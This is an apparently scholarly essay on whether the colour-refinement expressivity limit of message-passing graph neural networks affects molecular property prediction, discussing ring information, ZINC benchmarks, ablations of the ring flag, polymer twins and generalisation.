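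Others think real datasets almost never contain molecules that colour refinement cannot tell apart but that have different target values, so a network's performance depends on training and generalisation. Zopf (2022) makes this argument most bluntly in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*. Some researchers who build more expressive networks agree. *Learning the Neighborhood* (2025) presents a network that outperforms a GIN variant on the artificial graphs of Abboud and colleagues, which colour refinement cannot separate. The paper still describes the practical value of this extra power for molecules as limited, because colour refinement already distinguishes nearly all samples in molecular datasets.

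### How rarely real molecules look alike

Zopf ran colour refinement on eleven standard collections of graphs, six of molecules or proteins and five of social networks. A graph counted as identified if no different graph in its collection had the same colour counts. One round identified every distinct graph in eight of the collections, and 94% to 95% in NCI1 and NCI109, two sets of about 4,100 molecules each. Three rounds identified every distinct graph in these ten collections. In the eleventh, MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, one round identified 32% and three rounds identified 96%.

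Zopf also computed the best accuracy that any network limited by colour refinement could reach. For each group of graphs with the same colour counts, the best possible prediction is the group's most common label. After three rounds this ceiling was 99.8% for NCI1, 99.9% for NCI109 and 100% for MUTAG, where graphs with the same colour counts always shared a label. The lowest ceiling was 63%, on a set of film-collaboration graphs. Only 19% of those graphs are unique, and identical graphs often carry different labels, so no deterministic method could do better, whether or not it is limited by colour refinement.

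Trained networks score far below the accuracy that their expressivity allows. In a 2021 comparison by Bodnar and colleagues, a GIN classified 82.7% of NCI1 correctly and their network with ring cells 83.6%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. A much older method, which compares molecules by their colour counts from colour refinement, scored 86.0% even though it cannot distinguish molecules with the same counts. On this dataset, at least, something other than expressivity determined the ranking.

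Ring membership itself is also easier to predict on real molecules than the theorem might suggest. Wojtuch, Danel and colleagues (2023), in *Extended study on atomic featurization in graph neural networks*, trained GCNs to predict which atoms are in rings, using only the elements and the bonds between atoms. The data were 50,000 molecules from the ZINC database, a fifth of them held out for testing:

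| Layers | Atoms classified correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88.4% |
| 2 | 94.1% |
| 3 | 97.0% |
| 4 | 98.0% |
| 5 | 98.7% |

Part of the improvement comes from adding layers, which let an atom receive information from more of its ring. More layers do not help the network distinguish an atom that links two rings from similar-looking atoms in larger ring systems. Drug-like molecules contain many such linkers and few of those ring systems, however, so "no ring" is usually the right guess. An error of 1.3% is still about one wrong atom in every three or four molecules of 23 atoms, a typical size for ZINC.

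Pellizzoni, Schulz and Borgwardt (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks Can (Often) Count Substructures*, report the same result for counting. Message-passing networks count substructures quite accurately on several real datasets, although they cannot do so on all graphs. To explain this, Pellizzoni and colleagues derive conditions on the substructure and the graphs that are sufficient for exact counting, and find that many real datasets meet them.

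### Identifying a molecule is not learning a property

Zopf's ceilings do not show how well a model would predict the labels of new molecules, because computing them requires the label of every graph in the collection. A lookup table could likewise identify every molecule in NCI1 and predict nothing about a new one. With no rounds of colour refinement, when the input is only the number of atoms of each element, the ceiling on NCI1 is already 91.3%, but this does not mean that a molecule's activity depends mostly on its formula.

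Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Representational Learning*, replaced a growing share of the labels in three molecular datasets with random ones and left the molecules unchanged. A message-passing network still reached a training loss near zero, so it could tell the molecules apart well enough to memorise random labels, but its error on new molecules rose sharply.

A network's success at telling molecules apart can also hide its failure to tell single atoms apart. For example, a three-layer network can separate cyclohexane from nonane by size alone, but it cannot separate a carbon in cyclohexane from the middle carbon of nonane.

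A ring count in the input can make a regularity easier to learn even if the network could already distinguish every molecule in the training set. Zopf accepts that expressivity does not guarantee generalisation, but the paper's conclusion that expressivity cannot be the reason a more expressive network scores higher does not follow. Training matters as well. In Zopf's tests, a one-layer GIN fitted 99.3% of the labels of NCI1 but only 88.1% of those of NCI109, although both ceilings were above 99.5%.

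### The gains on ZINC

The best-known evidence that the limit reduces accuracy comes from a benchmark of 12,000 molecules from ZINC. The target is calculated from a formula rather than measured. The formula estimates how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water, then subtracts penalties for being hard to synthesise and for having rings of more than six atoms. The target therefore depends on ring size by definition.

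The table gives mean absolute errors from Bodnar and colleagues' 2021 comparison, so lower is better. The Graph Substructure Network (2020) receives counts of small patterns at each atom.

| Network | 12,000 molecules, no bond types | 12,000 molecules, bond types | 250,000 molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.408 | 0.252 | 0.088 |
| Graph Substructure Network | 0.139 | 0.108 | – |
| Network with ring cells | 0.115 | 0.079 | 0.022 |

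Training on twenty times as many molecules greatly reduced the GIN's error, but it reduced the error of the network with ring cells by at least as large a factor. The network with ring cells had about a third of the GIN's error on the small set and a quarter on the large one. If the GIN's only problem had been a shortage of examples, the ratio of the two errors should have moved towards one.

These results are seriously confounded. Both of the better networks receive their ring information from a search that runs before training. For the ring cells, that search listed every chordless ring of up to 18 atoms. The GIN receives no such information, so the table cannot show whether the design of the layers contributed to the better results.

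Luo, Shi and Wu (2025), in *Unlocking the Potential of Classic GNNs for Graph-level Tasks*, retrained a GCN, a GIN and a GatedGCN, which weights each message with a trainable gate. They added six familiar techniques: bond features, normalisation, dropout, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), a small extra network after each layer, and random-walk return probabilities as an encoding. The improved networks ranked in the top three on all 14 datasets and first on eight, ahead of many graph transformers.

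On ZINC their errors were 0.076, 0.065 and 0.077, about as low as the 0.079 of the network with ring cells. But the name "classic" is slightly misleading, because the return probabilities contain ring information that message passing cannot compute. Without these probabilities, the errors rose to 0.127, 0.123 and 0.174.

The plain GIN with bond types had an error of 0.252 in 2021. The 2025 version without the encoding has an error of 0.123, and none of the techniques behind that gain take the model beyond the limit of colour refinement. Adding the encoding lowers the error to 0.065. Better engineering and ring information therefore each roughly halved the error. This split is only approximate, because the figures come from two studies and the techniques interact. For instance, removing the residual connections from the finished GIN increased its error more than removing the encoding did.

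The encoding mattered less consistently on ogbg-molhiv, where the target is a laboratory measurement of whether a compound inhibits HIV. Removing it lowered the GIN's AUC from 79.3 to 77.9, well within the spread between runs, but lowered the GCN's from 80.1 to 75.9. The dataset's inputs already include whether each atom is in a ring, so missing ring membership alone cannot explain the GCN's drop.

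### Weak baselines and old datasets

The published error of a plain GIN on the small ZINC set is 0.252, 0.408 or 0.526, depending on the study and the inputs. The same new network can therefore look like a large or a small improvement, depending on which figure it is compared with. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, lists badly tuned baselines, selective comparisons and outdated datasets as common problems in the field. *Graph Learning Will Lose Relevance Due To Poor Benchmarks* (2025) adds that current benchmarks often overlook real-world problems and lack consistent evaluation rules. Bahi observes that the designs at the top of public leaderboards are seldom deployed.

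This criticism weakens the evidence on both sides. Part of the improvement reported on ZINC in 2020 and 2021 came from comparison with poorly tuned baselines. Zopf's evidence that look-alikes are rare comes from small, old collections, including ENZYMES, which Ritzert counts among the legacy datasets. A set of 188 molecules is unlikely to contain many look-alikes.

### Removing the ring flag

The most direct test of whether ring membership matters is to remove the ring flag from a model's inputs. Wojtuch and colleagues gave each atom up to six inputs: element, number of non-hydrogen neighbours, number of hydrogens, formal charge, a ring flag and an aromaticity flag. For each selection of inputs, they trained 100 configurations of a GCN with a mean readout and kept the one that did best on validation data.

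The experiments used four datasets. Two record how long compounds last in liver preparations, with 1,819 compounds tested in rat liver and 3,578 in human liver. QM9 gives computed free energies of small molecules, 5,000 of which were used for training. ESOL gives the solubility in water of 1,128 compounds. The experiments split ESOL once at random and once by scaffold, which keeps all molecules with the same ring framework together, so the test molecules have frameworks absent from the training set. The table gives mean squared errors.

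| Dataset | All six inputs | All but the ring flag | Element only | Element and ring flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat liver | 0.182 | 0.181 | 0.214 | 0.194 |
| Human liver | 0.218 | 0.223 | 0.246 | 0.235 |
| QM9 | 9.193 | 8.278 | 26.369 | 89.794 |
| ESOL, random split | 0.118 | 0.119 | 0.159 | 0.115 |
| ESOL, scaffold split | 0.166 | 0.185 | 0.235 | 0.237 |

With the other five inputs in place, the ring-membership flag made almost no difference on three of the five tests, and on QM9 the error was a tenth lower without it. Removing the flag clearly raised the error only on unfamiliar ring frameworks, by 11%. The flag would be expected to help there if rings matter, but that test set has only about 113 molecules. Wojtuch and colleagues report that the variance of the errors was below 0.001 outside QM9, which allows a standard deviation of up to 0.03, more than any of these differences.

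The last two columns show how noisy such comparisons can be. Adding the flag to the element cut the error on ESOL's random split by more than a quarter but more than tripled the error on QM9. An extra input cannot reduce what a network can represent, so the QM9 result must come from training or the choice of configuration.

The ablation also removed only part of the ring information, because it kept the aromaticity flag. Every atom of a benzene ring was still marked, and only non-aromatic rings such as cyclohexane lost their mark. In the ESOL scaffold test, networks without the ring flag often made mistakes on compounds with non-aromatic rings and on rings containing nitrogen. A clean ablation would remove both flags and keep everything else.

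Networks do use the ring flag when it is provided. Wojtuch and colleagues applied GNNExplainer, a method that scores how much a prediction depends on each input, and counted an input as ignored if it was present in a molecule but scored no higher than the average. Three networks trained on the rat data, differing only in their random starting weights, ignored the ring flag in 2%, 8% and 3% of cases and the aromaticity flag in 13%, 5% and 37%. Removing the ring flag left the error on the rat data unchanged, so a network that relies on it heavily can evidently use substitutes when it is missing.

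The limit is easy to overlook because standard chemistry software routinely labels which atoms are in rings. *SolPredictor*, a network that predicts solubility, is typical. It uses the open-source toolkit RDKit to give each atom nine inputs, including its atomic number, its charge and whether it is in a ring. The circular fingerprints that chemists used before graph networks also include ring membership in their initial description of each atom. A network given this information never has to detect a ring, so its good scores don't show whether it could.

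### Polymers that message passing confuses

The limit arises in ordinary chemistry with polymers. A polymer is a long chain of repeating units and can be modeled as an infinite chain. In *MIPS*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2025) prove that a message-passing network with a mean readout gives the infinite chain the same output as a single unit whose two ends are bonded to each other. The infinite chain is a covering graph of this closed unit.

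Joining the ends of a polymer's repeat unit creates a ring that the polymer does not have, so different polymers can end up with the same graph. Suppose that graph is a five-membered carbon ring bonded to a six-membered one. Cutting a bond in the five-membered ring gives a polymer with five backbone carbons per unit and a cyclohexane ring attached to one of them. Cutting a bond in the six-membered ring gives six backbone carbons per unit and an attached cyclopentane ring. Every message-passing network therefore gives the two polymers the same output. It also gives the carbons from the five-membered ring the same embeddings in both, although they are in a ring only in the second polymer.

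Wang and colleagues call such polymers twins. To address the problem, they add a trainable vector to the inputs of all atoms in the backbone, including those in any rings it runs through. They tested this on eight properties. The share of variance that the predictions explained rose from 0.409 to 0.457 for the tendency to crystallise and from 0.904 to 0.915 for the bandgap of a chain, an electronic property. It rose by 0.008 or less for the other six. The two datasets with the largest gains also have the most rings per polymer, as one would expect from the theory.

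However, the gain for crystallisation is within the spread between test folds, so only the bandgap result is clear. The backbone mark is also useful information in itself, so it might help even on a dataset with no twins.

### When more expressivity hurts

If ring information helps, a network that can compute far more than ring counts might seem the safest choice. Maskey and colleagues tested this on 3,000 random graphs. They added up the triangles and four-membered rings in each graph and asked whether the total was above or below the median. All the networks classified more than 99% of the training graphs correctly, but they differed on new graphs:

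| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain message passing | 84.9% |
| With counts of triangles | 86.6% |
| With counts of rings up to length 4 | 97.9% |
| With counts of rings up to length 7 | 96.6% |
| Subgraph network | 86.2% |
| Folklore pair network, the most expressive | 84.5% |

The pair network did no better than plain message passing, even though only the pair network can compute the relevant counts. Direct access to the right counts improved results by about 13 percentage points. Maskey and colleagues explain this with a bound on the test error that grows with the distance between the test graphs and the nearest training graphs. The more structure a network can detect, the further apart the graphs are for it, and this extra distance does not help if the labels do not depend on the extra structure. The bound is too loose to predict an error rate, with values around 10,000 for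 an error that cannot exceed 1, and Maskey and colleagues offer it only as a qualitative guide.

A related result concerns margins, the distances a network's embeddings put between classes. According to *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, Franks and colleagues showed in 2024 that more expressivity improves generalisation only when it also produces larger margins. Neither result is evidence that the limit is harmless, since plain message passing was wrong about 15% of the time on a question about rings in the experiment with random graphs. But the results do give reason to doubt the habit of responding to the limit with the most powerful network available.

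### Evidence that would decide the question

Counting look-alikes in large chemical libraries would measure how often the limit forces an error. Zopf's largest molecular collection had 4,127 graphs, while public databases hold millions of compounds, and the chance of finding look-alikes grows with the number of pairs. The count should also include single atoms and bonds that have the same colour after, say, five rounds but differ in ring membership. For whole molecules, the study should compare the difference in measured properties between look-alikes with the measurement error.

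To measure how much harder a property is to learn without ring information, which a census would not show, one could train the same network with the same tuning budget on several versions of the same molecules: without ring or aromaticity flags, with the flags, with return probabilities, and with ring cells. The target should be a measured property, because the formula for ZINC's target includes rings. The test molecules should have ring frameworks that are absent from the training set.

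The training set would then grow in steps. If the missing information limits the network, the gap between the versions should remain, and should be widest for molecules with non-aromatic rings. If the network only needs more examples or better training, the gap should close. The ZINC figures from 2021 fit the first outcome, but they come from a single target and a poorly tuned GIN.
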